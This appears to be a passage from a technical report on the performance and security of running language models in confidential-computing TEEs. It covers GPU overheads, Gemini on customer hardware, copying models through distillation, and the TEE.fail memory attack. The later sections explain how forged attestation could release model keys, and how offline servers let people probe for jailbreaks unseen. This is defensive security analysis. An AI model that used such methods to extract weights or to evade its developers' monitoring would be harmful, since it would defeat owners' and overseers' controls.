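A CUDA graph records many GPU commands so that the main processor can replay them with a single command. To measure its effect, Asad and Grunseid wrote a small program that imitates a 36-layer language model producing one token for each of eight requests. Without a graph, the program sends 181 separate commands for each step.

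| How the program sends commands | Ordinary | Confidential | Slowdown | Added per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separately | 2.64 ms | 6.36 ms | 2.41× | 3.71 ms |
| As one graph | 2.50 ms | 2.59 ms | 1.04× | 0.09 ms |

For a 50-token answer, confidential mode adds 186 milliseconds with separate commands and 4.5 milliseconds with a graph. Ahmad and colleagues set 50 tokens as the limit for their robot's answers in Leeds. The 186 milliseconds is several times what a nearby server saves on the network, while the 4.5 milliseconds is negligible.

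Asad and Grunseid attribute the whole slowdown to the 12 microseconds per command, but 181 commands at 12 microseconds each account for only 2.2 of the 3.7 milliseconds. Either commands take longer in a full step than in isolation, or something else adds the remaining 1.5 milliseconds.

Real serving software rarely records a whole step in one graph. vLLM, for example, splits the recording at every attention layer and still sends about 185 commands per step. In a test of Qwen3.5-9B on vLLM with eight requests, confidential mode cut throughput by a third, from 1,772 to 1,179 tokens per second. It added 2.3 milliseconds to each step, nearly all of it from the extra time per command. With graphs turned off, throughput fell by almost half, from 246 to 127 tokens per second.

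### A disagreement about the cause

Yin and Wang, who work at the confidential computing company Phala, ran Qwen3.6-27B on a B300 using vLLM with graphs on. With 128 requests in progress, throughput was 26 percent lower in confidential mode. They traced almost the entire slowdown to 1,138 small copies to the GPU. Each took 1.39 milliseconds in confidential mode and 0.03 in ordinary mode, accounting for 1.54 of the 1.56 seconds lost. They estimate that setting up any transfer takes about 330 microseconds, whereas Asad and Grunseid put the setup time for a small transfer at 3 to 6 microseconds.

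Yin and Wang tried to rule out commands as the cause by recording 96,000 matrix multiplications as one graph, which ran at normal speed. But a graph needs only one command to start, so this test cannot measure the overhead of thousands of separate commands. They also report that turning graphs off slowed both modes equally, which is harder to reconcile with the B200 results. NVIDIA says that sending work to the GPU is often the larger source of overhead for inference.

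Both explanations may be right for the systems tested. The two teams used different GPUs, drivers and versions of vLLM, and each slow copy on the B300 also allocated new memory. Operators can address both causes by sending work in fewer, larger pieces and by not making the main program wait for each copy.

Yin and Wang tested two ways to avoid the waiting. One was to change a vLLM setting so that vLLM no longer tries to prepare the next step during a copy, which raised confidential throughput from 3,550 to 4,104 tokens per second. They put the remaining overhead at about 1 percent compared with an ordinary machine using the same setting, but that setting slows ordinary machines down. The ordinary machine produced 4,522 tokens per second with its normal setting, so turning on confidential mode still reduces throughput by 9 percent.

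The other method lets a separate thread wait for the copy while the main program continues. With 512 requests, it raised throughput in confidential mode from 5,026 to 5,518 tokens per second, compared with 6,020 in ordinary mode. By Yin and Wang's own figures, this closes half the gap and reaches 92 percent of ordinary throughput, although they describe it as closing up to 92 percent of the gap. Asad and Grunseid made the same kind of change to SGLang, but as of June 2026 it was not yet standard in released serving software.

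Faster GPUs lose a larger share of their performance in confidential mode because they finish the calculations sooner while the communication overhead stays the same. Yin and Wang measured a loss of about 10 percent on the RTX PRO 6000, the card that Akamai rents out, and 26 percent on the B300 with the same workload. The B300 needed a newer version of vLLM, which may account for some of the difference.

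This table gives the losses as a share of ordinary throughput:

| Test | GPU | Model | Software | Throughput lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | H100 | Mistral-7B | Not named | 15% |
| Wang and colleagues | H100 | Qwen3-30B-A3B | Not named | 17% |
| Schambach and colleagues | H200 | Llama-3.1-8B | Early 2025 release | 26–39% |
| Asad and Grunseid | B200 | Qwen3-8B | Stock | 34–39% |
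| Asad and Grunseid | B200 | Qwen2.5-72B | Modified | About 1% |
| Asad and Grunseid | 8 × B200 | MiniMax-M2.7 | Modified | About 3% |
| Yin and Wang | B300 | Qwen3.6-27B | Stock | 21–26% |
| Yin and Wang | B300 | Qwen3.6-27B | One setting changed | 9% |
| NVIDIA | B300 | Qwen3.5-397B | Modified | 1–7.5% |

The highest losses in the table are for models with about 8 billion weights on unmodified software. Small models also gain the most from a nearby server, so edge sites that run them on unmodified software could lose the most. All results of 3 percent or less come from companies that sell confidential computing. Their explanations are detailed enough for others to test, but an owner should repeat the measurement with its own model.

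### The first token, and sites with few users

Edge sites often handle only a few requests at a time, and their users care about delay more than total output. Asad and Grunseid give both measures for Nemotron-3-Super-120B, an NVIDIA model that they ran on one B200 with graphs for every stage:

| Requests at a time | First token, ordinary | First token, confidential | Added delay | Throughput lost |
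|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 355 ms | 380 ms | 25 ms (7%) | 3.2% |
| 32 | 625 ms | 689 ms | 64 ms (10%) | 2.5% |
| 64 | 1,286 ms | 1,337 ms | 51 ms (4%) | 2.5% |

In every row, confidential mode affected time to first token more than throughput. With stock SGLang and 64 requests, Qwen3-8B's time to first token rose 58 percent, from 259 to 409 milliseconds.

Using graphs also affected delay more than turning on confidential mode did in this test. In confidential mode with 16 requests, using them for the prefill, when the model reads the whole prompt before producing anything, cut Nemotron's time to first token from 1,114 milliseconds to 380. Ordinary mode gained about as much, so a badly configured server nearby can easily respond more slowly than a well-configured one much farther away.

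For a single user at a time, the best evidence is from the H200. Schambach and colleagues found that confidential mode delayed the first token by 38 percent with 32-token prompts but only 11 percent with 1,024-token prompts. The GPU has more to calculate when the prompt is longer, so the fixed communication delay is a smaller share of the total time.

Asad and Grunseid measured no loss of throughput for MiniMax-M2.7 with one or eight requests at a time, and the confidential runs were slightly faster. But single runs in this test vary by about 2 percentage points. A 2,048-token answer to one request took almost 12 seconds, and 2% of that is about 240 milliseconds, so the test could not have detected an added delay of 50 milliseconds.

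With 32 requests, the results for MiniMax-M2.7 hide an almost constant delay behind a falling percentage. If the test always had 32 requests in progress, the average time for each one was

*time per request = requests in progress × tokens per answer / total tokens per second*

Confidential mode added about 0.8 seconds to this time with both 256-token and 2,048-token answers. With the shorter answers, the time rose from 4.8 to 5.6 seconds and throughput fell by 14 percent. With the longer ones, the time rose from about 25.4 to 26.2 seconds and throughput fell by about 3 percent. Asad and Grunseid attribute this constant delay to encrypted traffic between the eight GPUs during prefill, which does not depend on answer length. An edge provider could therefore truthfully advertise a 3 percent overhead for this model even though each user waits about 0.8 seconds longer.

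The eight-GPU results don't include time to first token, so it isn't clear how much of the 0.8 seconds comes before the answer starts. NVIDIA's B300 article lists time to first token as one of the metrics measured, but its results table omits it.

### When the nearby server still wins

A protected server nearby gives a faster answer than an unprotected one farther away only if

*round-trip time saved > confidential overhead + time lost to slower hardware + extra time in queues*

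All the terms must cover the same part of the answer, such as everything up to the first token.

Suppose the nearby server saves 50 milliseconds on the network, both servers have the same hardware and no queue, and the first token takes 300 milliseconds in ordinary mode. If confidential mode on the nearby server had an overhead of 21.8 percent, the figure for Mistral-7B, it would add 65 milliseconds, and the first token would arrive 15 milliseconds later than from the distant server. An overhead of 3 percent would add 9 milliseconds, and the token would arrive 41 milliseconds earlier. The break-even overhead is 50/300, or 16.7 percent. The 21.8 percent came from an overloaded server and the 3 percent is a throughput figure, so neither predicts the delay a real user would see.

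Measured first-token delays from the B200 are a better guide. Here they are set against the round-trip savings from the 5G study (26 milliseconds) and from Singapore (64 milliseconds):

| Model and load | Added by confidential mode | Edge saves 26 ms | Edge saves 64 ms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron, 16 requests | 25 ms | 1 ms sooner | 39 ms sooner |
| Nemotron, 32 requests | 64 ms | 38 ms later | No difference |
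| Qwen3-8B on stock SGLang, 64 requests | 150 ms | 124 ms later | 86 ms later |

A robot that needs the complete answer before it can act also pays for every token after the first:

*confidential overhead = delay added to the first token + number of later tokens × delay added to each*

On stock SGLang, each token from Qwen3-8B took 2.8 milliseconds longer in confidential mode. A 50-token answer would arrive about 290 milliseconds later, which is far more than any edge site in the earlier measurements saved on a round trip. Modified software would remove nearly all of the added delay after the first token.

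Confidential mode also lengthens queues, because the same traffic takes up more of a slower machine's capacity. By the formula used for Akamai's network, a 50-millisecond job takes 250 milliseconds on average at 80 percent load. If confidential mode lowers throughput by 3 percent, the average rises to 294 milliseconds, which cancels most of a 50-millisecond saving in network delay. With a 15 percent loss, it rises to one second. At 30 percent load, these losses add only 3 and 20 milliseconds. A site that runs in confidential mode therefore needs more spare capacity than its throughput loss alone suggests.

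The rule assigns the whole overhead to the nearby server, which is right if the alternative is the owner's own data centre. But an owner who rents cloud servers may want confidential mode there too. The overhead then applies to both options and largely cancels out, so the choice depends on distance, hardware and queues, as it would without protection.

### Loading and swapping models

The slow encrypted path matters most when a machine starts and loads the model. A model with 70 billion 16-bit weights takes up 140 gigabytes, and copying it to a GPU at 10 gigabytes per second takes 14 seconds. Elsewhere in their study, Asad and Grunseid report only 3.5 gigabytes per second for copies to the GPU in confidential mode, compared with 51.6 in ordinary mode. At those speeds, copying the same model would take 40 seconds in confidential mode and less than 3 in ordinary mode. The machine also has to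 decrypt the owner's file first. One processor core can decrypt about 13.9 gigabytes per second, so this step adds about 10 seconds unless several cores share the work.

Ordinary loading software can be far slower than the hardware allows. Yin and Wang loaded gpt-oss-120b, a model of about 63 gigabytes, onto a B300 in confidential mode. Loading took 287 seconds with vLLM's default loader and 8.4 seconds with their own. They describe this as a 34-fold slowdown from confidential mode, but both times are for confidential mode, and they give no time for a non-confidential machine. The RTX PRO 6000 took almost exactly as long with each loader, so the GPU was not the bottleneck.

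Their loader opens several CUDA contexts, which are separate sessions between a program and the GPU. All encrypted copies within one context share the same few channels and queue behind one another. Several contexts together reached 34 gigabytes per second on the B300, compared with 11 for a single one. Asad and Grunseid found that extra threads didn't help, but they tested threads within a single context. Creating eight contexts took 5.2 seconds and closing them took 3.9. The 8.4-second result depends on creating them before loading and closing them afterwards in the background. When the contexts stayed open, loading took 20 seconds.

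Attestation adds little to a cold start, and individual requests don't wait for it. Schambach and colleagues measured an average of 1.16 seconds to attest the processor and GPU together. Their verifier ran on the same machine and skipped some checks because the processor was a pre-production model, so a full remote check would take somewhat longer.

A GPU that switches between models has to load weights each time. Martínez Ibarra, Stephen and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs*, tested this on one H100 that could hold only one of three models at a time, each 16 to 27 gigabytes. Requests for all three arrived in irregular patterns over 20 minutes, and the server collected them into batches before switching. Throughput was 45 to 70 percent higher in ordinary mode, so confidential mode lost 31 to 41 percent. The confidential machine completed about 50 percent of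 requests within a 40-second limit, compared with 70 percent for the ordinary machine. Once a model was on the GPU, both modes processed requests at the same rate, so nearly all the loss came from loading.

Confidential mode slows models even more when they are too large for the GPU's memory, because parts of them must repeatedly cross the encrypted path while the model is answering. *PipeLLM* (2024) reports that confidential mode cut throughput by up to 88.2 percent in such a case.

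Long conversations can cause a similar problem even when the weights fit. A model stores intermediate results for the text it has already processed in a KV cache, and a busy server moves some of them to main memory until the user returns. In Yin and Wang's test on the B300, bringing back a cache of about a gigabyte increased the first-token delay from 405 milliseconds to 935. The vLLM setting that had improved throughput reduced it to 413. On the RTX PRO 6000, saving only the parts of the cache that had appeared at least twice cut the first-token delay in confidential mode from 1,615 milliseconds to 544.

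For an edge provider with one or two GPUs at a site, these results favour keeping a single model on each GPU. The site can then offer only one or two large models, and requests for any other model must go to a site that already has it loaded, possibly as far away as the cloud region.

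## Gemini on servers Google does not own: a frontier model on outside hardware

Google serves most versions of Gemini, its family of closed models, from its own data centres. Since 2025, customers have been able to run some Gemini models in their own buildings through the Google Distributed Cloud product line. Although the customer holds the machine, Google keeps the weights secret, partly through confidential computing.

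Google announced the plan in April 2025. Shirodkar (2025), in *Bringing Gemini and Google Agentspace to you on-premises*, promised a public preview by September on NVIDIA Blackwell servers, which customers could buy from Google or other suppliers. OpenAI and Anthropic did not let customers run their latest models on premises at the time, according to TechTarget's *Google Gemini 2.5 Pro extends on-prem GenAI support*.

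Google Distributed Cloud comes in two versions. *New innovations in Google Distributed Cloud* (Sambi, 2026) describes the connected version as running on the customer's own hardware, with Google managing the software. The air-gapped version has no link to Google or the internet, and Google supplies the hardware. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported in August that the air-gapped version was generally available with Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro. Gemini entered public preview on the connected version on 3 September, according to Google Cloud's *Gemini on Google Distributed Cloud connected API release notes* (2025).

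In April 2026 Cirrascale, a hosting company in San Diego, began offering Gemini on servers that either it or the customer owns. In November Google announced plans to also put Gemini on Google Cloud Dedicated, a version of its cloud that local companies operate, mainly for European customers. 葉 (2026) reported in *Google 將 Gemini 引進主權雲 斷網仍可獨立運作一年* that Google had given no launch date.

| Offer | Hardware | Link to Google | Gemini version named | Status |
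|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connected | Customer's own | Constant | 2.5 Flash on H200; "latest Flash" on B200 and B300 | Preview |
| Air-gapped | Supplied by Google | None | 3.5 Flash | On general sale |
| Cirrascale | Cirrascale's or the customer's | None needed between updates | Not specified | Preview in April 2026 |
| Google Cloud Dedicated | Run by a local partner | Can be cut for 12 months | Not specified | Planned |

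Flash models are smaller, faster Gemini models. In 2025 the air-gapped version also had the larger 2.5 Pro, but the 2026 announcements name only Flash models, and these arrive later than in Google's own cloud. Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* (2026) list Gemini 3.5 Flash as generally available in that cloud on 19 May 2026. *Google adds AI & partner tools to air-gapped cloud* (Lagonsin, 2026) reported its general release on the air-gapped version on 30 October, more than five months later. By then Google Cloud was serving the newer Gemini 4 Argon from its own data centres. A thief who broke into one of the outside servers would therefore get a valuable model, but probably not Google's best.

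### The connected server

Google has published the most detail about the connected version. It runs on a single Dell XE9680 server with two Intel processors and eight NVIDIA H200 GPUs, which together have 1,128 gigabytes of memory. Google Cloud accepts no other configuration. The machine weighs 113 kilograms and draws up to 11 kilowatts, according to Google Cloud's *Installation requirements*, so it needs a server room. The customer buys the server from Dell and maintains it, and a Google technician visits to install the software.

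In mid-2026 this was still a trial. Google Cloud's *Order Gemini on Google Distributed Cloud connected API*, last updated in July, allows customers to use the preview only for evaluation and testing, and only in 15 countries. They may not use it in production or show its output to a third party.

The model runs inside confidential virtual machines, which are meant to protect both model weights and prompts while in use, according to Google Cloud's *Gemini on Google Distributed Cloud connected API documentation*. The machine must maintain a "heartbeat", a regular exchange with Google that confirms its attestation. If the heartbeat stops for more than 30 minutes, the virtual machines shut down until it resumes.

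The heartbeat works much like the renewable leases in the key-release designs, with a term of half an hour. A customer who disconnected the server to keep using a model that Google had withdrawn would gain only 30 minutes. The same limit affects honest customers, because an internet outage longer than 30 minutes stops the model even though it runs on site.

The required firewall settings suggest what else crosses that connection. The server must be able to reach Google for management, attestation, model downloads and a "recitation check". In Google's cloud service, recitation means an answer that repeats existing text too closely. Google promises that customers' data stays on their premises, but its installation guide does not explain what the server sends for this check.

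The H200 probably doesn't encrypt its links to other GPUs, since the H100, which belongs to the same generation, doesn't. If Gemini is spread over several of the eight GPUs, these links mostly carry intermediate results, so someone who tapped them would learn more about the conversations than about the weights. The B300 servers that Google now offers encrypt these links.

NVIDIA describes the protection more narrowly than Google does. In its account of the partnership, NVIDIA promises to protect users' prompts and fine-tuning data but does not mention Gemini's weights. IT-Online reports that NVIDIA's technology also protects sensitive code in the Gemini models.

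### What Cirrascale's chief executive told reporters

The strongest security claims come from Dave Driggers, Cirrascale's chief executive, interviewed in VentureBeat's *Google's Gemini can now run on a single air-gapped server* (2026). The product is a Google-certified Dell server with eight NVIDIA GPUs. Driggers said that the model exists only in volatile memory and is lost as soon as the power is off.

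Google's documentation for the connected version doesn't confirm this. It lists six drives, 92 terabytes in all, for the data of the confidential virtual machines that serve Gemini, but doesn't specify whether that data includes the weights. A server that kept no copy on disk would also have to fetch the whole model again after every power cut, which a disconnected machine cannot do. Driggers may have meant that the readable copy exists only in memory and an encrypted copy stays on disk, as in NVIDIA's reference design.

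Either arrangement protects against someone who steals a drive or a server that is switched off. Neither helps once the model is running.

Driggers also said that any violation of the confidential computing rules turns the machine off and leaves a marker on it, and that it then has to go back to Cirrascale, Dell or Google. Google documents a milder response for its connected version, a shutdown that ends when the heartbeat returns. A disconnected server has no heartbeat, so it would have to detect tampering itself. Driggers did not say what it can detect. Software can detect a failed security check and a sensor can detect an open lid, but a probe that only reads signals from the memory wiring might trigger neither.

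VentureBeat concluded that even someone in physical possession of the hardware cannot access the model. NVIDIA promises less, since its reference design lists physical attacks among the threats it does not cover. The TEE.fail attack directly tests VentureBeat's claim.

The third claim concerns ownership. Driggers said that the deployment is "completely outside of Google". Cirrascale delivers Gemini through Google Distributed Cloud, although VentureBeat contrasted the deployment with that product. Google's connected version was already running on customers' own servers in 2025. A disconnected machine that Google does not own would be new, because Sambi describes the air-gapped version as using hardware from Google, and Cirrascale says in its press release that customers can run Gemini fully air-gapped.

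Driggers expected general sales to begin in June or July 2026. A search found no announcement that they had.

Other suppliers are preparing similar machines. Dell plans to offer Gemini 3 Flash on its newer XE9780 server with B300 GPUs, and to let customers join several servers for larger jobs.

### How far low delay explains the demand

Shirodkar gives four reasons why organisations keep their data on site: regulation, sovereignty (keeping data under a particular country's laws), latency and the volume of data. Cirrascale's press release also lists low latency, along with data residency and compliance. In the interview, Driggers gave the main reasons as trust, security and guaranteed performance. He put banks first among the likely customers because regulators require them to keep control of their systems.

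Guaranteed performance affects delay but depends little on distance. Driggers complained that response times from public services vary, which happens when many customers compete for the same GPUs. A customer could fix that by renting dedicated GPUs, even in a distant cloud region. Requests can also queue on a single on-site server. Cirrascale sells software that gives some users priority and limits how much text others can send, which would be unnecessary if capacity were plentiful.

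The best evidence for the delay argument is a statement by Junhee Lee, chief executive of Samsung SDS, in Sambi's announcement. Lee says the company runs Gemini locally to predict machine failures and check product quality, "avoiding cloud latency". Neither Lee nor Google, Dell or Cirrascale gives any measurements.

The earlier measurements give a rough estimate of how much time such a customer might save. Edge sites saved 26 to 64 milliseconds over cloud regions, and a server on the premises would save at least that much because its round trip is well under a millisecond. If Gemini takes two seconds to write an answer, the saving is 1 to 3 percent of the wait. If a camera on a production line needs only a one-word verdict that takes 200 milliseconds, the saving is 12 to 24 percent, before any overhead from confidential computing. Reducing network delay is therefore a plausible reason to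 run the model nearby for quality control, but not for a bank's document search.

The list of countries supports the same conclusion. Most of the 15 countries where Google offers the connected version already have a Google cloud region, so many customers there could get a short round trip without buying a server. Driggers also mentioned smaller countries where Google has no data centre. Users there are farthest from the cloud and would save the most time, but he gave local data laws as the reason to sell to them.

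Running Gemini on outside hardware is therefore good evidence that a leading developer will trust confidential computing with valuable weights, but weak evidence that customers want such deployments to reduce delay. Cirrascale also allows only one customer at a time on each server, whereas an edge provider would want to share each machine among many.

### What other closed-model developers offer

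OpenAI and Anthropic have moved towards hiding customers' data, a different aim from protecting model weights. On 25 November 2026, OpenAI began testing Private Inference with a small group of customers. *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference* (Faisal, 2026) reports that prompts and answers stay encrypted while isolated, attested hardware processes them, so OpenAI cannot read them. The published account does not describe OpenAI putting its weights on customers' machines.

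Anthropic's scheme, EFS, also concerns data rather than model weights. It leaves stored data in the customer's cloud account under the customer's keys. 凤凰网's *OpenAI测试私密推理功能* (2026) reports that Anthropic announced EFS in September and planned to make it fully available in the autumn.

The nearest equivalent to Google's offer is SpaceXAI's use of confidential computing on Dell servers. Suppliers are also selling products that let other developers do the same. VAST Data (2026), a data storage company, launched one in September for running closed models on infrastructure that the models' owners don't trust. It describes a standoff in which companies won't send their data to an outside model and developers won't let their models run where the data is kept.

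OpenAI and Anthropic can run their models on attested hardware in their own data centres, which can reassure customers that nobody reads their prompts. This avoids the risk Google takes by putting its model weights on outside hardware. It doesn't help customers whose data must stay on their premises or who have no network connection.

### Copying a model through its answers

A customer who cannot read the weights can still ask the model questions, and that is enough to make an imperfect copy. The method is called distillation. The copier sends the original model a large number of prompts, saves the answers and trains a second model to produce the same ones. For each answer, training reduces

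*loss = −Σ log q(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)*

Here *x* is the prompt, *yₜ* is the *t*-th token of the original's answer, and *q* is the probability that the copy assigns to that token, given the prompt and the tokens before it. The loss falls as the copy becomes more likely to reproduce the original's answer.

Each saved token shows only what the original model output. Some services also return the probabilities of alternative tokens. A copier can train the second model to match all of these probabilities, and so get more information from each answer.

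Someone who steals the weights gets the exact model, including abilities that nobody thought to ask about, and can run it immediately or retrain it to remove its safety limits. Distillation gives an approximation that is best on the subjects the copier asked about, and it requires a reasonably good starting model and the computing power to train it. Distillation also takes time, so an owner who notices it can stop it partway, but the owner cannot take back stolen weights.

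Developers have reported large attempts to copy their models through cloud services. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Google reported the same month that someone had sent Gemini more than 100,000 prompts to try to copy its reasoning, and that Google's systems had recognised the attempt as it happened.

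A customer with its own server would not need fraudulent accounts. Google does not publish how fast Gemini runs on these machines, but the B200 benchmarks allow a rough estimate. In confidential mode, eight GPUs running MiniMax-M2.7 produced about 2,500 tokens per second in total across 32 simultaneous requests. At that speed, one server could produce 100,000 answers of 1,000 tokens each in 11 hours, and 16 million in 74 days. It would take less time if it handled more requests at once.

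The extra answers may cost nothing. Dell's *A Partnership Made for Data Control* advertises a fixed licence for each server and Gemini use "without limits, tracking or surprise costs". Cirrascale also offers a flat price for unlimited use. These terms suit an honest customer with heavy demand, but they also remove a bill that rises with use and a usage record, which might discourage or expose someone copying the model.

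Google knows who these customers are. It collects the serial details of each connected server before installation and sends a technician to the building, so a buyer can't easily pretend to be thousands of unrelated people. A bank that copied Gemini would risk a lawsuit and the loss of future models. An employee of the bank, or an intruder in its network, has less to lose and would need only permission to send prompts to try it.

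### What Google loses when the machine is offline

In its own cloud, a developer can compare the behaviour of many accounts, slow down or block a suspicious one, and change its filters the same day. Google keeps some of these abilities with the connected version. Customers must enable Google's logging, monitoring and metering services, which should at least reveal a sudden jump in use, and Google can stop the model by refusing to renew its attestation.

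The air-gapped version loses nearly all of it. Google Cloud's *Google Distributed Cloud air-gapped racks* describes a system "built to remain disconnected in perpetuity". SiliconANGLE mentions that the platform has audit logs and tools that detect harmful content, and Sambi describes a gateway that enforces quotas and logs every request. The customer can use these to catch an employee who misuses the system, but they do not warn Google if the customer misuses it.

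Updates take longer too. According to Driggers, a Cirrascale server needs a brief private connection to load a new model, and customers who never allow a connection receive a new server while the old one is wiped. If researchers discovered a jailbreak, a prompt that gets around a model's safety training, Google could block it in the cloud within hours, but it would keep working on a disconnected server until the server is replaced. Someone could also spend months looking for new jailbreaks on such a server without Google seeing any attempts, then use them against the cloud version if the two models are similar enough.

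Google's ability to withdraw a model depends on the same connection. The connected version stops half an hour after it loses contact. Google Cloud Dedicated can run for 12 months without Google, and its local operator can refuse updates, as 葉 reports. European governments want this independence in case Google or the American government tries to cut them off. But it also prevents Google from withdrawing a model that turns out to be dangerous, unless Google gives Gemini a separate time limit. Google has not said whether it will.

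### Controls that can travel with the model

The model's owner can put some of the missing controls inside the confidential virtual machine. If they are part of the software that attestation measures, the customer's administrator cannot remove them without losing access to the key. The simplest control is to have the inference server withhold token probabilities and the model's private reasoning, both of which help someone trying to copy the model.

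A usage limit can also run locally. If 1,000 employees each need 50 answers of 500 tokens a day, they use 25 million tokens a day, while the server in the earlier example could produce 216 million. Limiting output to 25 million tokens a day would increase the time needed to collect 16 million answers of 1,000 tokens from 74 days to 640, even if nobody else used the machine. The limit would have to be higher to allow for busy days, though, and a smaller, well-chosen set of questions might still be enough to copy one skill.

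Filters for harmful requests can also run inside the virtual machine, along with a program that checks for signs of distillation, such as thousands of prompts built on one template. Both are weaker than in the cloud. The program has access to only one customer's traffic, where a legitimate batch job may look much like distillation, and it covers only the tricks known when the owner built it.

Under Anthropic's EFS, automated monitoring sends its findings directly to the customer, so Anthropic's staff don't need to see them. This works when the customer wants to find an abuser among its own users, but not when the customer is the abuser. The model's owner could have the virtual machine write a log that only the owner can decrypt, and collect it when the server next connects or comes back for exchange. Many customers would object to a log they cannot read, particularly those who bought a disconnected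 machine so that nothing would leave it. They might more readily accept a log of token counts, without prompts or answers.

Usage limits and expiry dates require a record that the customer can't reset. If the count of tokens used is only in volatile memory, restarting the server resets it to zero. If it is on a disk, the customer can save a copy of the disk and restore it later, and encryption does not help because the old copy is genuine. The usual remedy is a hardware counter that can only go up, which the software compares with the number on the disk. Google's certified server contains a Trusted Platform Module, a small security chip that can provide such a counter, though Google does not say that it uses the chip this way. Customers would notice no difference if the server only restarted when planned, but after an unexpected power loss the two numbers might not match, and someone from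 Google would then have to visit before the model would start again.

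## TEE.fail: a physical attack on the memory of confidential servers

In October 2025, researchers at Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix published TEE.fail, an attack on the memory of servers that run confidential virtual machines. With physical access and less than $1,000 of equipment, they extracted the secret key an Intel server uses for attestation. With that key, they could produce valid attestation for an unprotected computer. If a model owner's key service accepted the attestation, it would send that computer the key to the weights.

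The attack uses an interposer, a small circuit board between a memory module and its slot, to record the encrypted data travelling to and from the processor. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier estimate of about $170,000 for such equipment, but the researchers built theirs from second-hand parts. The attacker also needs control of the server's operating system, which a platform operator already has, along with access to the building. Goodin (2025), in *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses*, reports that one version fits in a 17-inch briefcase and that the attack takes three minutes, after which the device does not have to be connected again.

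The Intel servers had every security update and Intel's "UpToDate" status. The researchers also took secret keys from a confidential virtual machine on AMD's Zen 5 server processors, which have a newer defence against this kind of attack. They ran GPU programs outside any TEE and still passed NVIDIA's attestation.

### Equal contents give equal ciphertext

Server processors encrypt memory in blocks of 16 bytes. The ciphertext *C* depends on three things:

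*C = E(K, a, P)*

*K* is the memory key, *a* is the block's address and *P* is its contents. No other input changes between writes, so writing the same contents to the same address always produces the same ciphertext. Cryptographers call such encryption deterministic.

Suppose a program works through a secret number one bit at a time and writes each bit to the same block. Someone watching the memory wires sees only ciphertext, shortened here to two characters:

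| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secret bit | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Ciphertext, deterministic | Q7 | 3F | Q7 | Q7 | 3F | Q7 |
| Ciphertext, randomised | Q7 | M2 | 8D | K0 | 3F | W5 |

With deterministic encryption, the watcher knows that the number is either 101101 or 010010. If the program ever writes to that block a bit that the watcher already knows, the watcher can tell which number is the secret without breaking the cipher. With randomised encryption, the six ciphertexts show no pattern.

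The real attack works on the same principle. To sign an attestation report, the processor's software calculates a table of values that anyone could calculate, then uses successive pieces of a secret number to choose which entries to look up. Chuang and colleagues recorded the ciphertext of each table entry, matched the later lookups against it, and recovered the signing key from a single signature.

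This method suits keys better than model weights. A block holding eight 16-bit weights has 2¹²⁸ possible contents, far too many to list in advance, and the weights don't change while a model is answering. Intel (2026) says its memory encryption keeps data secret only from someone who sees the ciphertext once, and not while the data is changing. Weights come close to meeting those conditions, but they aren't necessarily safe. A timeline by Unmitigated Risk lists a 2024 attack, HyperTheft, that extracted model weights from ciphertext patterns.

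Keeping data secret is only part of what memory protection can do. It can also detect altered data (integrity protection) and old data that someone has put back (replay protection). Intel sets out what its two TDX modes offer against a physical attacker:

| Protection | Default mode | Optional stronger mode |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping data secret | Partial | Partial |
| Detecting altered data | No | Partial |
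| Detecting old data | No | No |

The last row matters because old ciphertext still decrypts correctly. If a program changes a setting from "allow" to "deny" and an attacker restores the earlier ciphertext, the processor reads "allow" and cannot detect that the value is out of date.

### Why chip makers chose this design

The first version of Intel's SGX, for personal computers, did not have this weakness. Sakurai (2026) explains in *TEE Anchor* that an extra input to the encryption changed with every write, so writing the same data twice produced different ciphertext. According to Goodin, Intel put SGX in personal computers first to stop users from extracting copyrighted material such as high-definition films. The expected thief was the machine's owner, and a model owner faces the same threat when a customer runs the server.

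That design protected at most 512 megabytes of memory according to Chuang and colleagues, or 256 according to Goodin, while server TEEs protect up to a terabyte. Changing the encryption with every write requires a record of each block's current version. If each 64-byte block had an 8-byte counter, the counters for one terabyte would take up 125 gigabytes. The processor would also have to fetch and check the counters, which slows memory down, and stop an attacker from restoring old ones.

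Even the partial integrity protection in TDX's stronger mode reduces the number of memory faults the server can correct, as Intel acknowledges. The mode attaches a check value of about 28 bits to every 64 bytes of memory and stores it in space otherwise used for error correction.

Intel told the researchers that it cannot change the encryption engine in existing processors with an update. Software can make the attack harder by mixing a changing number into sensitive data before writing it. One version pairs every 64 bits of data with a 64-bit counter, which doubles the memory required. That is practical for a few keys, but a model with 140 gigabytes of weights would need 280 gigabytes. Adding a random value only once is much weaker, because the attacker can still build a list of ciphertexts, though a longer one. Neither method prevents the attacker from replaying old ciphertexts.

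### From a stolen attestation key to the weights

An Intel server has a long-lived key called the provisioning certification key, which Intel certifies as belonging to a genuine chip. This key certifies a second key that signs attestation reports. Chuang and colleagues extracted the long-lived key and used it to certify a signing key of their own. They could then sign any report, even on a computer without a TEE or an Intel processor.

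The GPU check was easier to pass because NVIDIA's reports did not identify the confidential virtual machine that was using the GPU. The researchers could therefore present a genuine report from a GPU in another computer as their own. They demonstrated this on applications built with dstack, Phala's software for running programs inside TDX, including a chat interface for a language model. A user who checked the chat interface's attestation would have wrongly believed that the conversation was protected.

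The researchers did not try to obtain a commercial model's weights, but NVIDIA's key-release sequence relies on the same kind of evidence. A thief can forge a report that contains the owner's approved measurements and the thief's own public key. A key service that accepted the report would encrypt the model key with that public key, and the thief could then decrypt it. Encrypting the key for the attested machine normally stops an operator from reading it, but it would not do so here.

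The attacked server can be anywhere, not only at an edge site. If the key service accepts any up-to-date Intel server, a thief can buy one, extract its key at home and use that key to forge a report elsewhere. The secrecy of the weights then depends on the physical security of every such server ever sold. One successful forgery exposes the model at every site, even if the file is encrypted differently for each, because every version decrypts to the same weights.

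The thief still needs a copy of the encrypted weights and credentials that the key service accepts as a customer's. A platform operator normally has the weights on its disks and may have the credentials too. An outsider would have to steal both, and could still fail if the owner required further proof of which machine was making the request.

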